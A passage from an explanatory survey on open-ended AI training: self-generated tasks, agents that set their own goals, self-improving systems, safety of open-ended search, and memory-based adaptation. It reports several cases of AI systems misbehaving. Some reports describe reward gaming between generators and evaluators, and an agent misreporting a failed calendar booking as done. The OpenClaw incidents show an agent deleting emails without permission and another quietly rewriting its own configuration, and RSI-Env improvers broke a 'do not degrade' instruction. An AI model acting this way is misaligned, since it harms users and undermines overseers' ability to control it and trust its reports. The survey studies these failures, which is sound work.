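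Most of the improvement came from the puzzles, which resemble the generated games. On two competition mathematics tests, the largest model gained about one point, and the two smaller models did better with RLVE. Results for the tool environments were similar, with the largest model gaining 13.9 points on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled its training and 3.6 on the one whose tasks resembled it least.

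They also trained the largest model with parts of the system removed or replaced, and recorded each version's best average:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer rewarded by a signal based on past success | 55.9 |
| No outside documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| No training at all | 50.2 |
| Designer neither trained nor given a memory | 40.5 |

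This is better evidence for adaptive generation than the Craftax comparison, because every trained model had the same budget. A fixed set of games from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, gave about a third of SPADE's gain, and its benefit faded during training. The comparison still changes several things at once, since the GPT-5.5 games also came without a memory of what the solver found hard. The last row shows that bad generated tasks can noticeably hurt performance.

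The second row shouldn't count against learning progress, because nobody can measure progress on a newly written environment that has no history. Liu and colleagues instead compared the solver's success in each environment with its past average for the same type of skill. They acknowledge that this can give a mastered game as high a score as a hopeless one.

### Rejecting broken, unsolvable and repeated tasks

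Programs that write tasks also write bad ones. The three systems that generate code filter them in different ways:

| System | Broken | Unsolvable | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCode | Short trial run | Low learnability score, so rarely replayed | New parent once an offspring is manageable |
| Absolute Zero | Must run, avoid risky software packages and give the same output twice | Answer comes from running the program | Proposer sees earlier tasks and must write a different one |
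| SPADE | Syntax and execution checks, with extra checks for tools | No regret, and low marks for difficulty | New documents each round, plus a memory of earlier environments |

Absolute Zero gives the strongest guarantee that its tasks can be solved, because the computer has already produced a correct answer to every deduction or abduction task. In SPADE, an agent's failure to ever solve a game could mean that the game is hard or that it is faulty. For tool environments, SPADE therefore tests every success condition from several starting states and uses a language model to check that some tool can meet each condition.

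Problems in ordinary language are harder to check. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite school mathematics problems as it trains on them. In one problem, a fog bank crosses a city 72 miles wide. The model changed the problem so that the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and its speed "decreases uniformly" to half that by the far side. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is right if the speed falls evenly over time, but the crossing takes about 399 minutes if the speed falls evenly with distance.

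Röpke and colleagues rely mainly on the learnability score to remove such errors. If the stored answer is wrong, the model will rarely match it, so the success rate and the score stay near zero. This check fails when the model makes the same mistake in solving a problem as it did in writing it, which is plausible because one model does both. They also periodically return some original problems to the collection so that errors don't build up, and they reject any rewrite worded too much like its parent.

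### Repetition, taste and faulty rewards

Asking a model for something different doesn't keep its environments varied for long. Without outside documents, SPADE's designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of diversity, 100 of its environments counted as about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when each new environment started from a passage of mathematics or science. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Ivison that rewarding diversity directly also fails, because the proposer learns to satisfy the measure without producing real variety. Documents work better, but they bring back the dependence on human writing that self-generated tasks were supposed to remove. Even with the full system, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments generated late in training.

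A model that judges what is interesting learned its taste from people, so it will probably undervalue a skill that people have never found useful, much as Go commentators misjudged AlphaGo's 37th move. If the model is never updated, it can't correct this as the agent discovers more. But human taste can also identify tasks worth practicing that numerical scores miss. Pantè and colleagues showed a video model recordings of agents playing StarCraft battles. In one battle the agents never won, so their learnability score was zero, but the recording showed them gaining a clear advantage before losing to a single remaining enemy. The model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. However, OMNI-EPIC found video models too unreliable for deciding whether an agent had completed its task.

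Faulty reward code is harder to notice because the program runs normally and passes every check for crashes. Suppose a generated maze should give a point only for reaching the exit, but a coding mistake also gives one for walking into a particular wall. As the agent discovers the wall, its success rate climbs through 50%, so the maze scores highly on both learning progress and learnability. The generator may then produce more mazes with the same mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-generated training, warns that a learner, a task generator and an evaluator can adapt to one another in this way while performance by any independent standard stays flat or falls.

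## Agents that set their own goals

In most of the systems described so far, a selector picks a game or a language model writes one, and the agent plays it. Absolute Zero comes closest to an exception, because the model that solves the coding tasks also makes them up. An *autotelic* agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") sets its own goals and learns to reach them. In a maze with no reward for finding the exit, it might try to line up the crates against one wall. Nobody has written a rule for when the crates count as lined up, so the agent also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded.

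### The autotelic loop

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes autotelic agents as able to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals, and calls building them a major open challenge. Such an agent repeats five steps:

1. Represent the possible goals.
2. Choose one.
3. Act to reach it.
4. Judge whether the attempt succeeded.
5. Learn from the result.

*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) presents CARL, a compact example of an agent that sets its own goals. CARL acts in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each cell can take any value between 0 and 1. Some patterns in Lenia, called solitons, hold together as they move across the grid. Random changes to a few cells may change a soliton's direction, dissolve it or make it spread until it fills the grid. CARL draws a goal at the start of each episode, such as a direction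 in which a soliton should move. At every step, its policy takes the grid as input and raises or lowers the values of a few cells, and then Lenia's rule updates the whole grid. The policy learns from a reward that depends on the goal.

The trained agents found stable solitons more often than simple hand-made strategies did, and they could steer existing solitons with few interventions. People could also guide a soliton through a maze by giving the agent directions. This works because the policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an input, so either the agent or a person can choose the goal.

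The way an agent represents goals limits what it can attempt. If every goal is a direction of movement, the agent can't decide to split a soliton in two. Sentences can express far more goals, but many of those goals are impossible or hard to check. An agent can choose among goals using the selection rules from earlier sections, as MAGELLAN does with learning progress. It can also learn from failures. If it tried to push a crate to the north wall and the crate ended up at the east wall, the program can relabel the episode as a successful attempt to push the crate to the east wall.

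Judging success is harder. A few lines of code can check an agent's position or direction, but not whether it has built a decent shelter in an unfamiliar game. The system therefore needs a judge that can assess goals its designers didn't anticipate, and a large pretrained model is the obvious candidate. The judge's mistakes do the most damage when a goal is new and the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes but also 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts, about 93% of the attempts that pass are real successes. If it succeeds in only 5%, that share drops to about 32%, and the agent mostly learns to repeat failures. If the agent judges its own attempts, training can also make it more likely to pass failures, a risk with any reward the agent can influence.

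### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2*, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses Gemini models to choose goals and judge success. The agent is itself a small Gemini model that plays 3D games by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checked for success. Without this training, the same small model completed 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

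In a game the agent has never played, DeepMind replaces the programmed checks with two more Gemini models. The *task setter* gives the agent instructions, based on the current state of the game, that it can probably carry out from its current position. The task setter can also use the agent's past scores on different skills to focus on the weak ones. The *reward model* scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The system as a whole therefore chooses its own goals, though the policy still follows instructions from the task setter.

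DeepMind tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had left out of the agent's training. In the first experiment, people fixed the list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, so only the scoring was automatic. In the second, the task setter chose the tasks. A third experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic worlds an agent can move around in. The agent practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then faced natural landscapes it had never seen.

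| Experiment | Before self-improvement | After self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | Succeeded on fewer than a quarter | Succeeded on all, with a higher average score than experienced players |
| ASKA, tasks chosen by Gemini | Struggled with the crafting menu | Used the menu, and built a shelter within an hour |
| Genie 3, city scenes (training) | Initial scores | Higher on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more |
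| Genie 3, natural scenes (unseen) | Initial scores | Higher on most tasks |

These results depend heavily on how reliable Gemini's scoring is, because the reward model that trained the agent also produced the scores for the fixed tasks and the Genie 3 tasks. An agent can learn to score well with a particular reward model without getting better at the game. DeepMind adjusted the rubric until its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings, but it doesn't report how often they agreed. People don't always agree on whether an attempt succeeded, so DeepMind collects five ratings per video in its human evaluations. The lead over experienced players may also partly reflect the rubric, which lowers scores for unnecessary actions.

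The shelter is better evidence because progress in ASKA depends on the game's rules, not on Gemini's scores. The original agent made much less progress within the hour. The result shows that the later agent had learned useful skills from tasks Gemini chose. It doesn't show that the agent could plan its own way through the game, because people told it what to do at each stage.

### Thirteen agents on an island

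DeepMind still guided SIMA 2's task setter by telling it to favour skills that help a player progress. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) had no task. They were thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, and each spent thirty hours alone on a simulated island. Eko is the coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, with a virtual body that it controls through text commands. The island has hills and platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

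Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island, keeping only the agent's files, which included its notes on what it had done and learned. The model's weights never changed and there was no reward, so this was not reinforcement learning. When an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue.

A character file gave the agents some direction by describing Eko as curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things. All the agents in the main comparison had this file, but Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without it and with a shorter prompt.

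The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled the rock at rows of cubes and ran experiments on the island's physics. One spent an hour spelling its name in cubes. Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks it hadn't known about, with an hour for each. Thirteen new agents, identical to the originals except that their notes were empty, served as controls. The Spire in the table is the island's highest point.

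| Test | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

To check whether the notes caused the improvement, Cloos and colleagues deleted specific pieces of knowledge from them and repeated the tests five times. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. When the researchers removed every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown during a jump, which the island's designers hadn't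 known. Without its notes on this, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

The agents also had to judge their own discoveries, with uneven results. One reported a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timings, found that it had been picking the cube straight back up, and cancelled the record. Another wrote down that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that towers should be built by throwing. This belief was false, and the agent built taller towers after Cloos and colleagues deleted it.

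Thirty hours on the island made the agents more capable there, but the experiment doesn't show whether choosing their own goals helped, because no group spent that time on assigned tasks or random actions. A fair test would need such a group, with the same model, notes and time.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues would also hesitate to call this curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents explore by sampling varied actions from a model that stays the same. A curious agent would predict how its environment responds, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions that should improve them, and keep what it learns beyond the current conversation. In open-ended settings, it would also decide what to investigate. The island agents kept their discoveries and chose their own questions, and some of their experiments involved explicit predictions. But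 Cloos and colleagues studied behaviour and made no claim about the mechanism behind it, so we don't know whether the agents chose actions based on what they expected to learn.

### RSI-Env and the choice of what to improve

In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026), the agent's goal is to improve itself. The agent starts as Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, and a simple *harness*, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. It can rewrite the harness, train the model or do both. Each new version then carries out the next round of improvement, for up to ten rounds of three hours each.

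Three settings leave progressively more of the choice to the agent:

- In *Benchmark-Guided*, it gets a named benchmark to improve on and can ask for its scores.
- In *Capability-Directed*, it gets only a broad aim (reasoning, knowledge or the use of tools) and no benchmark scores.
- In *Open-General*, it must also decide what to improve.

A separate controller checks that each new version runs, but not whether it is better, so in the two freer settings the agent has to judge its own success with tests it writes itself. Qu and colleagues later measured the results on four benchmarks: science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and factual questions (SimpleQA). The scores below are percentages for agents that improved themselves. The Benchmark-Guided row combines three separate runs, each with its own target.

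| Goal | Science | Mathematics | Computer tasks | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Benchmark-Guided (target only) | – | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-General | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |

The agent given no direction rewrote its harness once, left the model's weights alone, and spent most of the remaining time testing and analysing failures. It reached the best science score in the table. The agent told to improve its knowledge raised its factual score from 82% to 85% with its first change to the harness. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88%. The agent told to improve its use of tools changed its harness seven times and never trained the model.

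More guidance helped with the computer tasks, where the score rose from 9.0% in the open setting to 14.6% with a broad aim and 18.0% with a named benchmark. On factual questions, naming the benchmark lowered the score by more than 16 points. Many of the differences are too small to interpret. Each system attempted the mathematics test's 30 problems three times, so the Open-General agent's improvement from 53.3% to 56.7% is only three more correct answers out of 90. Each row also appears to come from a single run per goal.

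The losses form a clearer pattern. Qu and colleagues repeated the two freer settings with stronger outside models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, making the changes in place of the agent itself. This gave twelve runs in all, and every one ended with a lower score than the starting system on at least one benchmark, although the instructions had told the improver to avoid this. In the open setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made ten changes to the harness in just over an hour, and the mathematics score fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. An improver that writes its own tests may miss a loss that those tests don't cover.

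### Useless skills and dangerous ones

The main objection to self-chosen goals is that the agent may become good at useless or harmful things. One of the island agents had the first problem. It arranged cubes into a new figure, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive hours, but it never learned to jump onto a platform, which the tests required. A selector based on variety would have rewarded these choices.

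Harm is a bigger worry once agents act outside simulations. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, and warn that it is more dangerous when the system acts immediately on what it finds. Even on the island, one agent threw its only ring into the sea to test how far it would fly. The next hourly reset brought the ring back, but no reset would bring back a wedding ring thrown by a household robot.

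*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why designers have less control over open-ended search than over ordinary reinforcement learning. It distinguishes what a designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward is at least meant to describe the desired result. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable. The paper's main example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use contraception and pursue substitutes such as sweet food.

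Ecoffet and colleagues see this gap as partly good. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, comes from pursuing goals other than reproduction. If the products of a search process never departed from its original incentives, the process might lose some of the benefits that made it worth running. That makes the problem harder, because designers would want some departures and not others.

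Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that a safety check can go out of date. Let h(A) be the harm that a future product or behaviour A would cause, and let M_t be what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

R_t(A) = E[ h(A) | M_t ]

The observer may find that the risk of the next behaviour is below an acceptable limit ε, while the risk of a later, more novel behaviour is above it. Testing an agent today therefore gives little information about the goals it will set for itself after another month of learning.

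Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. In one, an agent began deleting a user's emails after the program that condenses its memory dropped an instruction to ask first. In the other, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, and the first was working on a task its user had given it, but the incidents show how a long-running agent can lose or rewrite the limits it started with.

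### The Purpose framework

The usual reply is that designers can restrict which goals an agent chooses without choosing them all themselves. Baldassarre and colleagues develop this idea for robots in what they call the Purpose framework, which has three levels:

- A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants, for example fruit sorted into containers by type.
- A *desire* is the robot's internal version of a purpose. It can be a *need*, which the designer builds in, or a *mission*, which the robot learns from its user.
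- A *goal* is a specific state that satisfies the desire in one particular setting, such as apples in the basket and pears in the bowl.

A desire doesn't refer to any particular room or object, so the robot can keep the same desire in a new kitchen and work out for itself which goals would satisfy that desire there. Curiosity still drives the robot's exploration, but the desires direct it towards skills its owner is likely to want.

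The formal version describes a purpose P as a set of abstract situations, each with a utility u that says how desirable it is. Suppose a function f matches each situation in the robot's own representation to one in the user's. The robot's mission is then

M = { m : f(m) ∈ P }, with u(m) = u(f(m))

The mission contains every situation that the robot matches to something the user wants, and each has the utility the user would give it. The robot and the user sense the world differently, so Baldassarre and colleagues require the robot's goals and the user's goals to correspond to the same physical states. If f is wrong, the robot will work towards the wrong thing. They call this the purpose-desire alignment problem, and the formula describes a solution but not how to find one.

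A robot also has to weigh its desires against each other. Suppose it can practise with glasses or sponges. Glasses would satisfy its curiosity at 0.9 and its desire for safety at 0.5, while sponges would satisfy them at 0.3 and 1.0. If the robot averages the two scores, it picks the glasses, by 0.7 to 0.65. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a "hard hierarchy", in which the robot must satisfy the desire for safety completely before curiosity has any influence, so it picks the sponges. They suggest that priorities could also change with the situation, for instance by giving safety more weight when children or animals are nearby.

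### Evidence that limits can work

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting the choice of goals by keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, restricting how much each new product may differ from the last, and adding rules that hold in every situation. *OMNI* (2023) suggests using feedback from people or another AI to make its model of what is interesting less likely to pick dangerous tasks.

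These papers do not test any of these ideas. Sheth and colleagues present theirs as research directions, and *OMNI* calls for more research into how well feedback would work. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined robot in a simple grid world. Ecoffet and colleagues write that they offer few confident recommendations because the problem is complex and little studied.

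Experiments in SIMA 2 and RSI-Env indirectly support part of the reply, suggesting that people can point an agent in a useful direction and leave the details to it. In SIMA 2, DeepMind told its task setter which kinds of skill to favour, without listing the tasks, and the agent learned enough to build a shelter. In RSI-Env, all three agents given a broad aim improved on at least one related benchmark.

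There is much less evidence that people can keep an agent away from particular results. In the RSI-Env results, the closest thing to a prohibition is the instruction not to make existing abilities worse. All twelve runs in the freer settings broke it, though probably by accident. The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails had also received an instruction, but lost it from memory. Limits that the agent can't alter look more dependable. RSI-Env keeps its evaluation data and version records where the agent can't edit them, and Cloos and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet and the simulator's code. These barriers limit where an agent can act, but it can still choose a harmful goal within them.

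Ecoffet and colleagues also find mixed evidence in nature. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But cane toads released in Australia to control pests did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pests.

They propose experiments that would test the reply directly. In the simplest, a search program has to discover as many new behaviours for a robot as possible without ever trying one that makes it crash into a wall. In a harder version, the program gets two lists of results and must become very good at achieving everything on the first without ever finding a good solution to anything on the second. Researchers could then measure how much each kind of limit reduces novelty and how often it fails.

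If an agent sets itself 1,000 goals in a test and none is forbidden, the true rate of forbidden goals could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that set itself 10,000 goals a day would choose about 30 forbidden ones. This calculation also assumes that future goals resemble the ones tested, but an open-ended agent is supposed to keep finding different kinds of goals.

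## Adapting within a lifetime through memory

The island agents improved through the notes they kept, without any change to their model's weights. A reinforcement-learning agent can improve in the same way if its policy network has a memory, because its actions then depend on what it has stored as well as on its weights. An agent that remembers a dead end on the left can turn right the next time. Learning of this kind is called *in-context* adaptation, and it can take only seconds or minutes.

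### Learning to explore first

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a network to use its memory to solve new tasks. The agent plays the same task for several episodes in a row, called *trials*. It keeps its memory when the environment resets between trials. After the last trial, the program clears the memory and gives the agent a different task. The policy is π(a | h), where a is the next action and h is the history of observations, actions and rewards since the first trial. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the return summed over all the trials, averaged over many tasks. Because each task has a different solution, the weights have to store a way of finding solutions rather than the solution to any one task.

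Suppose a maze contains three coloured keys and a locked door. A hidden rule determines which key opens the door. The rule stays the same for three trials and may change with the next task. In each trial, the agent has time either to try one key, which earns 1 point if the door opens, or to collect some coins worth 0.4. These are the average rewards for three strategies:

| Strategy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Total |
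|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coins every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Try a random key every time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Try new keys until one works, then reuse it | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The third strategy earns nothing in the first trial two times out of three. But each failure rules out a key, so the agent always opens the door by the third trial. If it had only one trial per task, it would do better to collect the coins.

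Training doesn't always find the third strategy. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading meta-reinforcement-learning methods fail when exploring means giving up immediate reward. In the key game, an untrained network doesn't yet use its memory, so it earns 1.00 in total from trying keys and 1.20 from collecting coins. Training may therefore teach it to ignore the keys before it learns to remember them. The paper instead trains one policy to explore and another to exploit what the first has found, then combines them.

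### AdA

DeepMind showed in 2023 that this kind of training works on a large scale. Its agent AdA trained in a version of XLand that adds *production rules*. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Some rules are dead ends that destroy an object the agent needs.

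A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, AdA gets one to six trials of each task, and its input includes how many remain. Unlike the original XLand agents, it also observes its reward. Its memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that keeps internal activations from earlier steps and uses attention to find the relevant ones. This memory reaches back up to 1,800 steps, enough for six 40-second trials.

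DeepMind selected tasks with prioritised level replay, but estimated regret only from the last trial. A large error in the first trial may just mean the agent is experimenting. In the key game, even the best strategy has an average regret of 0.67 in the first trial but none in the third. Regret that remains in the last trial suggests that the agent can't solve the task even with time to adapt.

AdA's main single-player version has a transformer with 169 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps. For the first 4 billion steps, it also learned by distillation from a teacher that had trained from scratch and had a smaller transformer, with 23 million weights. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including one week for the teacher.

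*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. With a single trial, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't worsen its first attempt at a new task.

DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks. People can't clear their memories, so each person played a given task in only one session of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had also practised far more in XLand, for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second.

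People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those required difficult control. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that neither people nor AdA could solve some of the other tasks.

DeepMind then changed parts of the system, with one run per version because results varied little between runs:

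- **Memory:** An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a state of fixed size, failed to adapt. Adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's advantage.
- **Task selection:** Level replay and a filter like the original XLand's both did much better than random selection. Replay had the larger advantage when agents got many trials.
- **Teacher:** Without a teacher, a transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million. With a teacher, the larger one did clearly better.

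Larger networks, longer memories and more training tasks all raised scores, especially on the tasks where agents did worst. Increasing the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion helped a large network more than a small one, which suggests that large networks overfit to smaller sets of tasks.

Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Giving them a longer memory didn't help, because they had never learned to use it. When DeepMind trained agents on up to 24 trials and also gave them a longer memory, they kept improving for more than 30 minutes. This is still a short lifetime, and the program clears the agent's memory of each task before the next one begins.

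### Practising on self-imposed goals

AdA's goals come from XLand's generator. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, from January 2026, the system finds its own goals in grid worlds without rewards. Instead of learning progress, it measures how hard each goal remains after adaptation. The difficulty of a goal g is

d(g) = 1 − (successes in the last 5 episodes) / 5

Suppose an agent fails its first ten attempts at a goal but succeeds in four of its last five. Then d is only 0.2, even though the first attempts make the goal look impossible.

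The method, ULEE, repeats five steps:

1. A search policy explores a grid world, and some of the states it visits become candidate goals.
2. A second network predicts how difficult each candidate will be after adaptation.
3. The program picks a random goal with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The main policy pursues this goal for 20 or more episodes without clearing its memory. It doesn't receive the goal as an input, so it has to work out what earns reward.
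5. The results train the predictor, and the search policy learns to reach states that the predictor rates as difficult.

A goal normally specifies how many objects of each kind should be on the grid. The agent can change these numbers by triggering rules that turn one kind of object into another.

After 5 billion steps of this practice, the main policy was tested on held-out tasks with ordinary goals. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as either random moves or DIAYN, an older method that learns distinct skills without rewards. Its average return rose as much as threefold over 30 episodes, with its weights fixed. Measuring difficulty after adaptation instead of on the first attempt helped more on harder benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, however, the agent earned no reward on 60% of tasks.

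The skills also depended on what counted as a goal. On a task that requires unlocking a door, agents that had practised changing object counts averaged 0.75, while those that had practised reproducing exact arrangements of the grid averaged 0.02. In a large empty room, the second group scored 0.53 and the first 0.23, though these results varied widely between runs.

### Language models that learn from failed attempts

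A language model's context can act as a memory by holding a record of earlier attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use that record. The method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection that it can read during the next one. Each action gets credit for the return of its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the return of the next attempt and 0.36 times the return of the one after that.

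The table compares LaMer with the best standard reinforcement-learning method they tested. The figures are success rates in a crate-pushing puzzle, a mine-finding game and a simulated online shop:

| Task | Standard, first attempt | Standard, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
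| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

As in the key game, LaMer does worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop but better overall. The two methods trained on the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because it has to generate attempts one after another. When Jiang and colleagues removed the record of past actions and kept only the reflections, the model did slightly better in Sokoban and several points better in the other two tasks. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use only the reward of the final episode as the objective, so the agent isn't penalized for a poor start.

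### Voyager's library of skills

LaMer's reflections last for three attempts. Other language-model agents save notes or programs in files that they can use for much longer. The Continual-ARC benchmark compares such notes with weight updates. An early agent that saves programs is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which plays Minecraft using GPT-4. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's situation and writes a program to carry it out. The agent runs the program, and GPT-4 revises it using any errors and feedback from the game. When another copy of GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program as a skill. For later tasks, it retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match best, and new programs can call old ones.

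Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs, but never without the skill library. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the check for success reduced it by 73%. The check sometimes failed, for example by not recognising spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. GPT-4 also proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

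Wang and colleagues then put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts, usually within about 20 rounds. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but needed roughly 26 to 36 rounds. The library mainly saved time in this test, since GPT-4 already had a lot of information about Minecraft.

### OpenKAGE and shared knowledge

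In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents share what they learn. Three agents play in separate copies of the same Minecraft world, and each sets itself a goal every morning. At the end of a game day, each agent sorts its experience into two layers. Facts about its own life, such as the location of its camp, stay private. General lessons go into a shared network of linked concepts, along with the conditions under which they apply. Every two days, a language model merges duplicate lessons in the network and resolves contradictions. Programs go into the shared store unchanged, and only the agent that wrote a program may revise it.

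Over 30 game days, with ten groups per method, the results were:

| Method | Deaths per agent | Made diamond tools | Got obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager (reimplemented) | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo, which adapts past successes | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model without stored knowledge | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 | 4 |

Getting obsidian and reaching the Nether, a separate dangerous region, require a long chain of preparations. When agents called a saved program, another agent had written it more than 60% of the time. It isn't clear how much this sharing helped. Six agents got obsidian with sharing and two without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With two of the three other language models tested, OpenKAGE reduced deaths, but fewer agents made diamond tools than without stored knowledge (13 instead of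 29, and 10 instead of 15).

Yuan and colleagues also gave the knowledge of a group running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to a new group running on GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model in this world. The new agents died 19.7 times on average, compared with 25.7 for agents that started without this knowledge, and seven of nine found diamonds instead of three. Unlike learned weights, text and programs can simply be copied from one model to a different one. But all the main experiments used the same world seed, so the result doesn't show how well the knowledge would transfer to a different map.

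### Finite memory and faulty retrieval

AdA's memory of 1,800 steps covers four minutes at 7.5 steps per second. Language models can hold much more, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that break earlier instructions or repeat mistakes once their history no longer fits. Files remove the limit on storage, but the agent then has to find the right entry. *WorldMemArena* (2026) reports that errors can build on each other. An agent can't retrieve what it failed to record, and the resulting wrong answer may end up in its memory too. Retrieving more entries doesn't necessarily help.

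Even a relevant memory can hurt an agent's performance. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) traced 115 failures by coding agents to the agents' memories. The agents tended to apply an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task. In *REM* (2026), also about coding agents, the same stored experience helped moderately capable agents but lowered the scores of the strongest by several points.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the environment changes without warning. In one case, an agent has learned to list people in a calendar's "attendees" field, which is then renamed "guests". The agent still writes "attendees", the calendar ignores it, and the agent reports that it has scheduled the meeting, although the event has no participants.

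These tests used six language models. When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in at least 88% of tasks, while those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% because they rarely looked anything up. More experience made the problem worse. Checking the result after each action worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

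### New combinations of old parts

In-context adaptation may also be limited to what training has prepared the network for. An idealised agent would use its history to infer which task it faces:

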